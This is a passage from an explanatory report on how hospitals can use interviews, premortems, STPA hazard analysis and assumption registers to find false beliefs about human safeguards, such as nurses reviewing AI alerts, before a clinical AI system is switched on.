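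Most of this research aimed to describe skill, and sometimes to teach it. A project on FLORENCE, a program to help staff set ventilators for newborn babies with breathing difficulties, comes closer to a search for false assumptions. Baxter's *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems* starts from the problem that staff may reject a new medical system if it doesn't fit the way they work. While FLORENCE was still in development, the researchers analysed how the unit worked, then used the critical decision method to find local conditions that would affect the program's success. But they were asking what would make FLORENCE useful and acceptable, which is a broader question than whether its safeguards would work.

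The critical decision method focuses on unusual events, so it can miss problems that are part of the routine. Nurses who never look at the desk screen at night have no incident to report, because not looking is normal for them. A walk through an ordinary shift is more likely to reveal this. The method also depends on memory, and people can forget events or remember them as more orderly than they were. It is better for finding out what a nurse's judgment adds, and so what the ward would lose if she started relying on the software.

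### The premortem

People who know about a problem often keep it to themselves when everyone else seems happy with the plan. Patty McDermott (2023), who writes for MITRE, describes a 2022 conference class where Klein showed the audience the agenda and asked for questions or comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away, and nobody in the audience spoke.

Klein's remedy is the premortem, in which people suppose that a plan has already failed and explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) sets out the steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Working alone for a few minutes, everyone writes down reasons for the failure, especially those they would normally think it impolitic to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all. Afterwards,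 the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a premortem exposed a false assumption about deploying software. A team was preparing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. One member, who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting, wrote that an algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field and would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers had already created a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it, and the team adopted it. Klein is reporting on his own method, but the example shows what a good result looks like, because the exercise brought out both a problem and a solution that people had kept to themselves.

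In an interview about the deterioration alerts, the interviewer might say, "It's six months from now. A patient has died after an alert that nobody acted on. Take three minutes and write down how it happened." For each reason the person gives, the interviewer might then ask, "Has anything like this nearly happened already?" The second question matters more, because it moves the person from imagining a failure to describing something that happened.

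Articles about premortems often repeat the claim that the technique makes people 30% better at predicting problems. The figure comes from a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In Klein's wording, imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the experimenters counted people's reasons and did not assess their quality. Someone who would otherwise give ten reasons gives about thirteen, and the extra three could be worthless.

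In a later study, Collins, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining failure lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing cons alone. After thinking of solutions, the students who had imagined failure also regained more confidence than the other groups. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the students had found its real weaknesses.

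A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also summarises, did judge quality. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to assess a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, a scenario taken from a real project. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Independent experts scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible. They were also better at finding serious problems that the people on the real project had missed.

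Other comparisons gave mixed results. Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, found that teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem than when they checked their plan the standard military way. In one experiment, the premortem produced more reasons for failure than a method that asks people to imagine the worst case, but in another it did not. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so an interviewer with enough time could try each.

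Klein designed the premortem for a team, but most interviews are with one person. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared people who did a premortem alone with people who did one in a group, and found no significant difference in how far their confidence fell. The experiment had 43 students, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Peabody found that groups came up with more solutions than individuals. It may therefore make sense to collect reasons for failure in individual interviews, where a nurse can speak without her manager listening, and to leave solutions for a later group meeting.

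The exercise can also encourage people to blame somebody else. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident but put more of the blame on causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results. These tasks are very different from running a ward, but a manager might similarly explain the imagined death by saying "the nurses ignored the alert". The interviewer could then ask, "What had your own team done, or failed to do, that made this more likely?"

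### Asking two roles about the same thing

To find out whether two people believe different things, the interviewer asks them the same questions separately, without telling either what the other said. Questions about particular events work best here too, since a ward manager and a nurse may both agree that "alerts are reviewed promptly" but mean different things by it.

These answers from the invented hospital show what can emerge:

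| Question | Ward manager | Night nurse |
|---|---|---|
| How long does an alarm wait at night before somebody opens it? | "A few minutes." | "Mostly until we do the paperwork at four." |
| Who watches the screen when both nurses are busy? | "The healthcare assistant." | "Nobody. The assistant doesn't have a login." |
| What does "high risk" mean? | "A doctor should come within half an hour." | "Look in when you're next passing." |
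| What do you do if the doctor doesn't answer? | "Call the critical care team." | "Wait ten minutes and try again." |

At least one of them is wrong about the waiting time, and at least one is wrong about the assistant's login. Each correctly describes what they mean by "high risk", but their meanings differ, so the hospital has to choose one before it switches anything on.

A scientist in the study by Mothilal and colleagues replaced confidence scores with the risk labels "high", "medium" and "low" because users would read a difference between 0.95 and 0.97 as important when it wasn't. Mothilal and colleagues observe that these labels cause confusion too, because people differ over what each level of risk means. An interviewer could show the same label to the developer who chose it and the nurse who will read it, and ask both what somebody should do next.

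The technique is also useful because organisations don't share information evenly. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who work on complex systems or teach others to. One said that colleagues left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from safety staff they didn't consider "technical enough". If an interviewer had spoken only to those safety staff, the staff would have described the system without knowing which details they were missing.

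The researchers approached 37 people to get those eight interviews, and two of the eight asked to see the questions in advance. Martelaro and colleagues suspect that people find the subject sensitive because knowing about a risk can make them liable for it. Sending the topics beforehand is reasonable, but sending the exact claims is riskier, because a manager and a nurse who have both read "a nurse checks every alert" may agree on an answer before the interviews.

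When people in two roles agree, they may both have learned the same thing from the same training slide, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The interviewer should ask each of them, "How do you know?", and give more weight to "I was there on Tuesday" than to "that's the policy". No study has measured how many more false beliefs interviewers find by comparing roles than through separate interviews. The argument for comparing them rests on cases such as the disagreement over how much time the infusion pump would save.

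### An interview about one safeguard

The following interview is for a night nurse and covers human review of alerts. It takes about 40 minutes. The hospital hasn't switched on the new alerts, so most of the questions are about the ward's existing alarms.

1. "When was your last night shift, and where were you when it started?" This is easy to answer and fixes the conversation on one night.
2. "What was the first alarm you remember? How did you find out about it?" She may have heard it, seen it or learned about it from a patient's relative.
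3. "What did you do next?" The interviewer repeats this until the story reaches the point where somebody helped the patient or closed the alarm.
4. "What else needed doing at that moment?" The plan may depend on free time that nobody has.
5. "Which alarms that night did you open late, or not at all?" The wording treats a late alarm as normal, so that she doesn't have to confess to anything.
6. "How did you decide which ones could wait?" Her rule may be sensible, and the new alerts may break it.
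7. "When you check an alarm, what do you look at, and what would convince you that it was false?" If she looks only at the numbers that set it off, she has no independent way of catching the software's mistakes.
8. "Tell me about a time when you thought an alarm was wrong. What happened?" This can lead into the critical decision method if the incident is a rich one.
9. "Have you ever checked at the right time and still not been able to get help?" The interviewer also asks about checks that came too late or stopped too soon, because STPA treats these as separate ways in which an action can be unsafe.
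10. "Who does this while you're on your break?" The answer is sometimes a name and sometimes a silence.
11. "What would an agency nurse on her first night here not know?" Permanent staff may have stopped noticing what they had to learn.
12. "Suppose the new software had put an alert on the desk screen at ten past two that night. When would you have seen it?" She now has her own account of where she was at ten past two.
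13. "Imagine that it's six months from now, and a patient has died after an alert that nobody acted on. How did it happen? Has anything close to that happened already?"
14. "The managers expect a nurse to check every alert. How does that compare with the night you've described?"
15. "Who would disagree with what you've told me?" This gives the interviewer the next person to see.

The interviewer raises the managers' expectation near the end because a nurse who heard it first might describe her night to match. Asking "Do you check every alert?" is even worse than starting with the expectation, because a busy nurse can say "yes" and go back to work.

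The interviewer then talks to the ward manager and first asks about the decision: "What made you confident that nurses could check the alerts at night?" If the manager answers that nurses cope with the present alarms, the interviewer asks when the manager last watched a night shift. Questions 3, 10 and 13 need hardly any change for the manager, so the two sets of answers are easy to compare.

The proposed order and wording come from the techniques above, but nobody has tested this interview. A hospital should try it on two or three nurses first and rewrite any question that gets only the official answer.

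### Can an AI do the interviewing?

A hospital with 30 wards can't easily send an interviewer to every night shift. An AI interviewer could reach all of them, and several studies in 2026 tried AI interviewers on other topics.

In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) used a customised version of ChatGPT to interview people in Brazil about their software work. Half of the interviews were about restructuring code and half were about using AI in project management. Participants opened a link on their own device and talked to the AI for 10 to 15 minutes, at a time and in a language of their choice. The researchers analysed 66 submissions from three days, and a single human interviewer would struggle to match that pace.

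Sixty of the 66 respondents rated the experience positively, and 63 found the questions clear. But 19 complained of generic questions, 19 said the AI showed limited sensitivity to their answers, and 18 wanted more depth. When they compared AI with human interviewers, 25 leaned towards the human, 13 leaned towards the AI, and 28 chose the midpoint. The researchers heard only from people who had finished, so these figures exclude anyone who gave up in frustration.

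Participants in the study by Gheyi and colleagues sent in summaries that the AI had written. The researchers did not systematically collect the conversations, and they did not check any summary against its conversation. Two of the summaries were about code, although the participants had registered for the interview on project management. In a search for false assumptions, a summary could hide what the interview was meant to find. For example, it might turn "We don't look at that screen until we do the paperwork at four" into "staff review alerts periodically during the shift", which sounds like a working safeguard.

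An AI interviewer may also change the questions. If it rephrases "Which alarms did you open late?" as "Do you open alarms promptly?", the answers are no longer comparable and people may be inclined to say yes. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built to prevent this. The researcher writes the main questions and can require the AI to ask them word for word. The AI writes only the follow-ups, using the researcher's examples and what the person has just said. Separate checks determine whether the person has already answered a question, refused to answer, or been asked enough follow-ups. The platform can run on an organisation's own computers, which matters if nurses will talk about patients. In the study by Gheyi and colleagues, participants used their own ChatGPT accounts, and the researchers had no control over what data the company kept.

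In a pilot, Gårdhus and colleagues randomly assigned 40 university students to a chat interview with either a trained human or the AI. The interviews were about how students look for help with their studies. The AI could write questions faster, so it asked more per interview and collected more text overall. Answers were equally relevant in the two groups. They were slightly more specific with the human interviewers (3.8 against 3.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant.

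A result like that doesn't establish that AI and human interviewers are equally good. *Can AI interview?* (2026) makes this point and reports almost the same averages, so it may describe the same interviews. Its estimate is consistent with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points in specificity, and half a point would matter on this scale. Interviewers need specificity most here, because an answer like "the screen is behind the desk" can be checked, unlike "communication could be better". But the AI in the pilot was a small open model far weaker than today's best, and the human interviewers had to type, so we can learn little from the comparison about a current model or a person standing on the ward.

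The AI did better in market research. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared AI interviewers, human interviewers and a static interview on four groups of questions about products and brands. The AI covered more themes than the humans in three of the groups. On how people came to buy something, for example, it averaged 7.3 themes and the humans averaged 6.1. The humans got deeper answers in the remaining group, a short one about how people use a product, in what context and with what feelings. Of the four groups, this one is the closest to asking "where were you, and what else needed doing?"

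For now, a hospital could reasonably have an AI ask every night nurse the first five questions of the interview above, word for word, and keep the full transcripts. A person would then follow up on any answer that conflicts with the plan. No study has tested whether AI interviewers can find false beliefs about a safeguard, so a person should also interview a few of the nurses whose answers matched the plan.

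## How are answers turned into claims that can be checked?

After a week of interviews, the invented hospital has perhaps two hundred remarks about alarms, screens and doctors, most of them too vague to check as they stand. "We keep an eye on the screen" could describe a nurse who looks every five minutes or one who looks twice a night. To turn a remark into a claim, the interviewer adds who does what, how soon and how often, and names a record that could prove the claim wrong. The night nurse's remark about the paperwork at four becomes "between ten and four, staff open fewer than half of the alarms within 30 minutes", which someone can check against the alarm log in an afternoon.

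Two hundred such claims are still too many to test, and most could be false without putting a patient at risk. The hospital has to work out which ones patient safety depends on. The form that Mothilal and colleagues propose links one assumption to one target, but on a ward many people and machines affect each other. STPA, the safety-engineering method mentioned earlier, can account for these interactions.

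### The four steps of STPA

Older safety methods look mainly for parts that fail, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded on the way down. These signals were expected, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. The software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

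An analyst would go through the invented ward like this.

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is the loss of anything that stakeholders value, here a patient's life. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if other conditions are bad enough, for example "a patient is getting worse and nobody who could help knows it". The analyst also draws a boundary round the parts that the hospital can change, such as the rota and the position of the screen.

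2. Draw who controls what. Each person, team or machine that makes decisions is a *controller*. Arrows down from a controller show what it can make others do, and arrows up show the feedback it gets. The committee controls the ward manager through the written procedure, the manager controls the nurses through the rota, and the nurses look after the patients.

3. Find the unsafe actions. A full description covers who acts, what the action is, how it goes wrong, in what circumstances, and which hazard follows. For example, the night nurse doesn't call a doctor when an alert has appeared for a patient who is getting worse, so nobody who could help knows.

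4. Work out the scenarios behind them. The analyst asks why a sensible person would act that way. The nurse may never have seen the alert, or she took it for a false alarm, or she rang and nobody answered. Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as "an alert that nobody has opened after 15 minutes goes to a doctor's phone".

According to the handbook, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario they found, plus many more, and took less time and money. This account comes from STPA's inventors, and it doesn't cover how well the method works when much of the information comes from interviews. An analysis built on a manager's description of the ward will contain the manager's mistakes.

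### Where a false belief appears

Every controller acts on a *process model*, which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes as beliefs formed from feedback and other information. For a machine, the "belief" is only a stored value, such as the lander's "on the ground" while the spacecraft was in the air. For a person or a committee, it is what they take to be true about the thing they control.

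A faulty assumption can therefore appear in the diagram as a wrong process model. In its model of the ward, the purchasing committee assumes that nurses open alarms within minutes. The nurses' model of the software may include the belief that a patient without an alert is stable.

The assumption can also appear as a missing arrow. Nobody sends the committee the opening times from the alarm log, so its belief can stay wrong for years. To find missing arrows, the interviewer can ask each controller, "How would you find out if this stopped being true?" If the answer is "somebody would tell us", the interviewer can ask who would, and when anyone last did. Sending the committee the opening times every month would correct its current belief and let it notice the next change.

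A Dutch welfare office may have a gap of this kind. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, a rule-based tool that advises caseworkers on who qualifies for benefits. The participants were four municipal staff, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. The researchers interviewed the municipal staff, and six of the eight participants marked up a large map of the system in workshops.

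In its public register of algorithms, the city stresses that a caseworker has the final say. The researchers turned this reassurance into a testable chain. The loss is a wrongful refusal of benefits, the hazard is a tool whose reasoning is hard to follow, and the unsafe action is a caseworker's approval of a wrong recommendation. They also found that each complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, and possibly nobody reviews the complaints together to look for a recurring error. If so, the developer would get no feedback showing what to correct.

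When an official assessment asked the municipality how it measured the tool's errors, the municipality answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An interviewer who hears something similar should ask how anyone knows this. The study by de Troya and colleagues can't settle the matter because it included no caseworkers, so whether they catch Avola's mistakes remained hypothetical.

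### Unsafe actions as interview questions

The third step of STPA also supplies good questions, because analysts go through the same list of possible faults for every action. The basic list has four: somebody fails to act, acts when they shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or stops too late or too soon. De Troya and colleagues use a longer list of nine. The questions below apply that longer list to one action, a night nurse checking an alarm and calling for help.

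| How the action can be unsafe | Question for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Nobody does it when it is needed | "Which alarms did nobody open last night?" |
| Somebody does it when it isn't needed | "When did you last call a doctor to a patient who was fine? Who had to wait?" |
| Too early or too late | "How long after the alarm did you reach the patient?" |
| For too long, or not long enough | "After you'd checked, how long did you keep watching, and what made you stop?" |
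| In the wrong order | "Do you ever close an alarm before you've seen the patient?" |
| In the wrong circumstances | "Do you get alarms for patients who are already having end-of-life care?" |
| To the wrong person or thing | "Has a call ever gone to a doctor who wasn't on duty?" |
| Too strongly or too weakly | "What words did you use on the phone, and did the doctor hurry?" |
| With the wrong settings | "Who last changed the alarm limits for one of your patients?" |

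No interviewer would put all nine to one nurse about every action. The list is most useful for preparation, because people thinking about safeguards tend to think first of an alarm that nobody answers. It helps the interviewer consider less obvious failures, such as when a nurse closes an alarm on her way to the bed and is called elsewhere before she gets there, so the record shows nothing wrong.

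### Three AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three AI systems and wrote up the changes they needed as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Their methods of gathering information varied a lot.

The first system, under development in the Netherlands, gives early warning of sepsis in premature babies. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical model, to predict an infection before any clinician suspects it. A clinician makes the final decision. The lead author had one preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist and relied mainly on a published paper about the project.

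The second system was a program for an artificial pancreas, a device that injects insulin automatically. The program would learn from experience how much insulin each diabetic patient needs, and no human would approve the doses. For this system, she met every month for eight months with two researchers, one of whom had developed such programs.

The third case covered text-to-image tools, which artists use to draft storyboards for videos. She conducted eight interviews and ran a workshop with 15 people. Participants included artists who use the models and people involved in developing them.

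In each case she checked the resulting hazards against the literature and with subject experts. But the paper describes no interviews with the nurses or doctors who would receive the sepsis warnings. In one of its scenarios, a physician doesn't understand the reason for an alarm and orders the wrong test. This is plausible, and worth asking a physician about. STPA gives the interviewer a list of beliefs to test and a structure for recording the answers.

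In the sepsis case, a warning that doctors are free to ignore is feedback, and the doctor is the controller. But if the hospital requires doctors to use the tool, Rismani and colleagues argue, it constrains their decisions and so acts as a controller itself, even if it is labeled "decision support". A hospital that counts "a clinician makes the final decision" as a safeguard may have weakened that safeguard by requiring doctors to use the tool.

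This conclusion comes from drawing the diagram both ways, not from watching doctors use a mandatory tool. Interviews can test it in a particular hospital, where the pressure to follow the tool may be less obvious than a written rule. One participant in the Avola study, a legal adviser, observed that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, or have to justify in writing any departure from the tool's advice. An interviewer could ask, "When did you last go against the score, and what did you have to do afterwards?" If caseworkers can agree with one click but must fill in a form to disagree, the tool has more control over their decisions than the procedure suggests.

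PHASE changes STPA in several other ways. Analysts draw boundaries around processes, such as collecting data or using the output, because developers have limited control over what a model learns. They count losses of privacy or creativity as well as deaths and injuries. They also look for scenarios in which an update, retraining or a new use changes the system's behavior faster than anyone changes the safeguards. These scenarios matter for interviews because the same changes make the answers out of date.

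The diagram also helps interviewers decide whom to interview next. Suppose the sepsis warning contributes to a misdiagnosis. The cause might be a gap in the training data that the data team never discussed with the modelling team, a fault in the model, or a clinician who misread the alert. Each explanation calls for interviewing different people, and more than one may be true.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and simplifications affect the result, and suggest that several analysts compare their lists. They also say that "control" and "feedback" are poor descriptions of people working together. The ombudsman's staff in the Dutch study had a similar reservation, and one of them noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. It would also be hard to draw a nurse looking at her patient while she checks an infusion pump.

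### Which assumptions to check first

An STPA of even one ward can produce dozens of assumptions, and assumption-based planning is a way to choose among them. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it mainly for US Army planners. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* explains it with a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio.

The planner first lists the plan's assumptions and picks out those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan's success depends heavily on them, and *vulnerable*, meaning future events could make them false. If the dinner is a first date, the assumption that the other person is available is both. On the ward, so is the belief that a nurse can see the screen. The belief that the software runs on the hospital's computers is load-bearing, but one test will show whether it is true. Whether nurses like the look of the alerts is uncertain but hardly matters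 to safety.

For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planner then takes *shaping actions* to help keep it true, such as booking the table or moving the screen to where nurses work. The planner also takes *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car or sending unopened alerts to a doctor. Finally, the planner chooses a *signpost*, a sign that the assumption is failing. For the dinner, this could be a forecast of rain, and for the ward, a week in which alerts typically go unopened for twice as long as before.

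Dewar recommends showing other people the list with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". A newcomer will often add one that seemed too obvious to write down. This would be a good way to end an interview with a night nurse. He also warns that assumptions which were once explicit become hidden in standard procedures, until everyone accepts them and nobody can challenge them.

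There is little evidence of how well the method works. Dewar says that a typical application finds one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, but concedes that it is hard to count surprises that didn't happen. One of his examples is a manufacturer that, in its plans in late 2000, assumed the economy would keep growing. The head of planning was surprised when the consultants mentioned this assumption, and the market fell before the firm had fully considered that growth might stop.

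*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) applies these ideas to safety engineering and combines them with STPA. Leveson advises asking only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than estimating how likely it is to fail, because such estimates are often badly wrong. For example, Boeing's 787 had two battery failures in its first 52,000 flight hours, when the assumed rate was one in 10 million. Nearly every belief about a busy ward could plausibly fail, so assumptions have to be ranked mostly by how bad the consequences would be.

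Her account of the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, shows why somebody has to be responsible for each check. Collision prevention relied on at least three assumptions. The first was that two controllers would be on duty. At the Swiss centre handling the aircraft, this had been untrue at night for some time, and one conversation with a night controller would have revealed it. The second was that pilots would obey the cockpit warning system if it contradicted the controller, but nobody had checked whether they did. The third was that the airline was training its pilots to do this. It had not done so for a long time, and apparently either nobody was responsible for checking or whoever was responsible wasn't doing it.

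Leveson calls a warning sign tied to an assumption a *leading indicator*. (She uses "signpost" only for a foreseeable change, such as new construction, with a response planned in advance. Here the word has Dewar's broader sense.) Each indicator needs a written record of the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it fails. Numbers collected without a link to an assumption are of little use. NASA's space shuttle programme was gathering 600 measures a month just before it lost *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict the accident.

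### A worked example: eight hours for 135 alerts

Simple arithmetic can show how much a plan depends on an assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large hospital screens 1,000 patients a day for sepsis, and 50 of them have it. It plans to buy a model that flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and 10% of those who don't (a specificity of 90%). A small team of nurses, who already review alerts from an older warning score alongside other work, will review the model's alerts. A review takes six minutes on average.

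- True alerts: 50 × 0.80 = 40 a day.
- False alerts: 950 × 0.10 = 95 a day.
- Time needed: 135 alerts × 6 minutes = 810 minutes, or 13.5 hours.

The purchasing committee assumes that the nurses will review every alert. In interviews, the nurses say that between them they have eight hours a day for this, which is enough to review 80 alerts, or 59% of the total. If those 80 are chosen at random, they include about 24 of the 40 true alerts, and the share of sepsis cases caught through the alerts falls from 80% to about 47%.

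In general, alerts catch a share *s* × *r* of cases, where *s* is the model's sensitivity and *r* is the share of true alerts that somebody reviews. The vendor can supply *s*, but *r* depends on the hospital. This is a high estimate, because it assumes that nurses recognise every true alert they review, which experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt. However, staff may notice some of the missed patients without an alert.

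The nurses' eight hours is an estimate, and the hospital should test it before acting on it. It can start with the log of the older alerts, if the log records when each alert fired, who opened it, and when they opened and closed it. Multiplying the number of reviews a day by their average length gives the time the nurses already spend. If the log shows eleven hours of careful reviews on an ordinary day, the estimate is too low. But the log can't show whether a nurse had time to spare, and an alert opened and closed within three seconds hardly counts as a review, so someone should also sit with the team for a few shifts and time the work.

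The figure of six minutes per review needs the same scrutiny. If a review took four minutes, the nurses could get through 120 alerts, and the share of cases caught would rise to about 71%. At just over three and a half minutes, they could review every alert.

The hospital should also break the log down by hour. Suppose the alerts fire evenly round the clock but all eight hours fall between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. The nurses could review every daytime alert promptly and have time left for about 12 of the 67 from the night before. The daily total is still 80, but nearly everyone who becomes ill at night waits until morning or gets no review.

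The 47% also assumes that nurses choose alerts at random, and experienced nurses would probably do better. If they opened 36 of the 40 true alerts, the alerts would catch 72% of cases. If they opened all 40, the figure would return to 80%, and they would still have time to review 40 false alerts. But nurses can also choose badly, for instance by putting off the furthest wards. Since there are 95 false alerts and time for only 80 reviews, they could at worst open only false alerts and catch no cases.

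To find out how well nurses choose which alerts to open, the hospital has to check the unopened ones. If nurses chose at random, about 16 of the 55 unopened alerts would belong to patients with sepsis, and if they chose perfectly, none would. A doctor who doesn't know which alerts the nurses opened should read the notes of a sample of these patients. Counting recorded diagnoses isn't enough, because these patients may also have had fewer tests.

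Raising the alert threshold may be cheaper than hiring nurses. Suppose this lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 95%. The model would then produce 35 true alerts and about 48 false ones, which would take a little over eight hours to review. The nurses could review nearly all of them and catch about 68% of cases, even if they chose alerts at random. The less sensitive setting would therefore catch more patients, but nobody would discover this without asking the nurses how much time they have.

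### An entry in the register

An *assumption register* is a list of the beliefs that a decision depends on, with a plan for checking each one. The entry below continues the invented sepsis example. It uses Leveson's four items and adds an owner and a date for repeating the interviews. The hospital has decided that the alerts must catch at least 70% of sepsis cases to be worth switching on. At 80% sensitivity, the nurses would have to review about 88% of the true alerts (0.70 ÷ 0.80) to meet that target.

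| Field | Entry | Where it belongs in the hazard log |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The alerts catch at least 70% of sepsis cases. | Safety claim |
| Assumption | Nurses review at least 88% of alerts within an hour, day and night. | Control (something that reduces the risk) |
| Basis | The manager says there is "enough time". Five nurses estimate eight hours a day, enough for 59%. | How the problem came to light |
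| Effect if false | At 59%, chosen at random, the alerts catch about 47% of cases. | Risk evaluation |
| Owner | Deputy chief nurse | Person responsible for the control |
| Test | Four weeks of opening and closing times from the older alerts, by hour, plus three observed shifts | Evidence for the control |
| Signpost | More than 91 alerts a day, or fewer than 88% opened within an hour, in any week | Monitoring |
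| Action | Raise the threshold, or send unopened alerts to the duty doctor. Switch off if neither works. | Further controls |
| Next interviews | Eight weeks after launch, and after any change to the model, the rota or the wards covered | Review date |
| Status | Interviews contradict the assumption. Do not switch on before the test. | Status of the hazard |

The entry has two signposts, the number of alerts a day and the share opened within an hour, because the first can give earlier warning. Eight hours of work covers 88% of the alerts only if there are no more than about 91 a day. The number of alerts can pass that limit before a backlog builds up, but the share opened within an hour falls only once patients are already waiting.

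The owner should be someone who can get the data and has the authority to change the rota or switch the alerts off. The manager of the review team knows more about the work but would be reporting on their own team's lateness. The eight-week interview date is a guess at how long people take to settle into new habits. The events that trigger an earlier interview are probably more important than the date, since a model update or a second hospital wing can suddenly make a true assumption false.

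### Hazard logs and safety cases in the NHS

Hospitals in England already keep a *hazard log* where such entries can go. It lists what could harm patients, what the organisation is doing about it and how much risk remains. A *safety case* is the argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The national standards for this work are DCB0129, for manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160, for the organisations that deploy them.

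The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the directory entry for DCB0160, lists that standard as active. NHS England calls both standards mandatory on its consultation page, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" them. Changes in the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow new standards to require compliance and to cover IT suppliers, and NHS England expects to use those powers when it revises the two standards.

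It also acknowledges that the present standards do not address the risks of AI well enough. Eleven focus groups in 2025 identified gaps in AI governance and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. Signposts would fit into that monitoring. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026. A month later the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) adds that the next phase of AI Airlock, a programme run by the medical devices regulator, will focus on AI devices already on the market.

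An interviewer can start with the supplier's documents. A hospital has the right to ask the manufacturer for its safety case report, according to NHS guidance for deploying organisations. The report covers the risks, the controls built into the product, and any "transferred" controls, which the hospital must put in place itself. "A nurse reviews each alert" could easily be a transferred control. The manufacturer then relies on the nurse to make its product safe, but the hospital may not have noticed that it is responsible for the reviews, and the nurse has probably never seen the document. Reading the transferred controls aloud to the people expected to carry them out would be a quick way to find false assumptions.

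NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements for suppliers say that a hazard log must track each hazard from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. A hospital can keep its own log to the same standard. In the sepsis example, the hazard would be "a patient with sepsis gets no timely review", and the log would list the nurses' review as the control. After the interviews, the hospital's clinical safety officer marks that control as unproven and raises the estimate of the remaining risk. The safety case can no longer rely on nurses reviewing every alert, so the hospital must either show from the log that the nurses' estimate is wrong or add a control, such as the higher threshold.

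The old version stays in the log with its date. A new manager who wonders two years later why the threshold is so high can find the reason there, along with the roles to interview before anyone lowers it.

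## Which beliefs about the model, its data and the work turn out to be false?

The register entry for the sepsis alerts was about a safeguard, the nurses' review. Organisations also make assumptions about the software and the place where it will run, and published studies have found five of these to be false. The assumption about the data is that the model will get the same sort of input in the field as in training. The two about the model are that a result means the same to its makers as to its readers, and that its measured accuracy is high enough for the job. The two about the work are that staff have the time and equipment for the new task, and that the tool solves a problem they have.

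Developers do hold false beliefs about their systems. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* lists "prior expectations" that the company's work on eye screening proved wrong, including that good performance in tests would carry over to real clinics and that AI would fit easily into existing work.

### Worse photos than the model was built for

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year but had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google had a model that could read a photo with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes, according to *Google’s medical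 AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when 11 Thai clinics tried the model. The researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months, before and during the model's use, to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. A separate study measured the model's accuracy at the same time. The paper was one of the first published studies of how such a system affects patient care.

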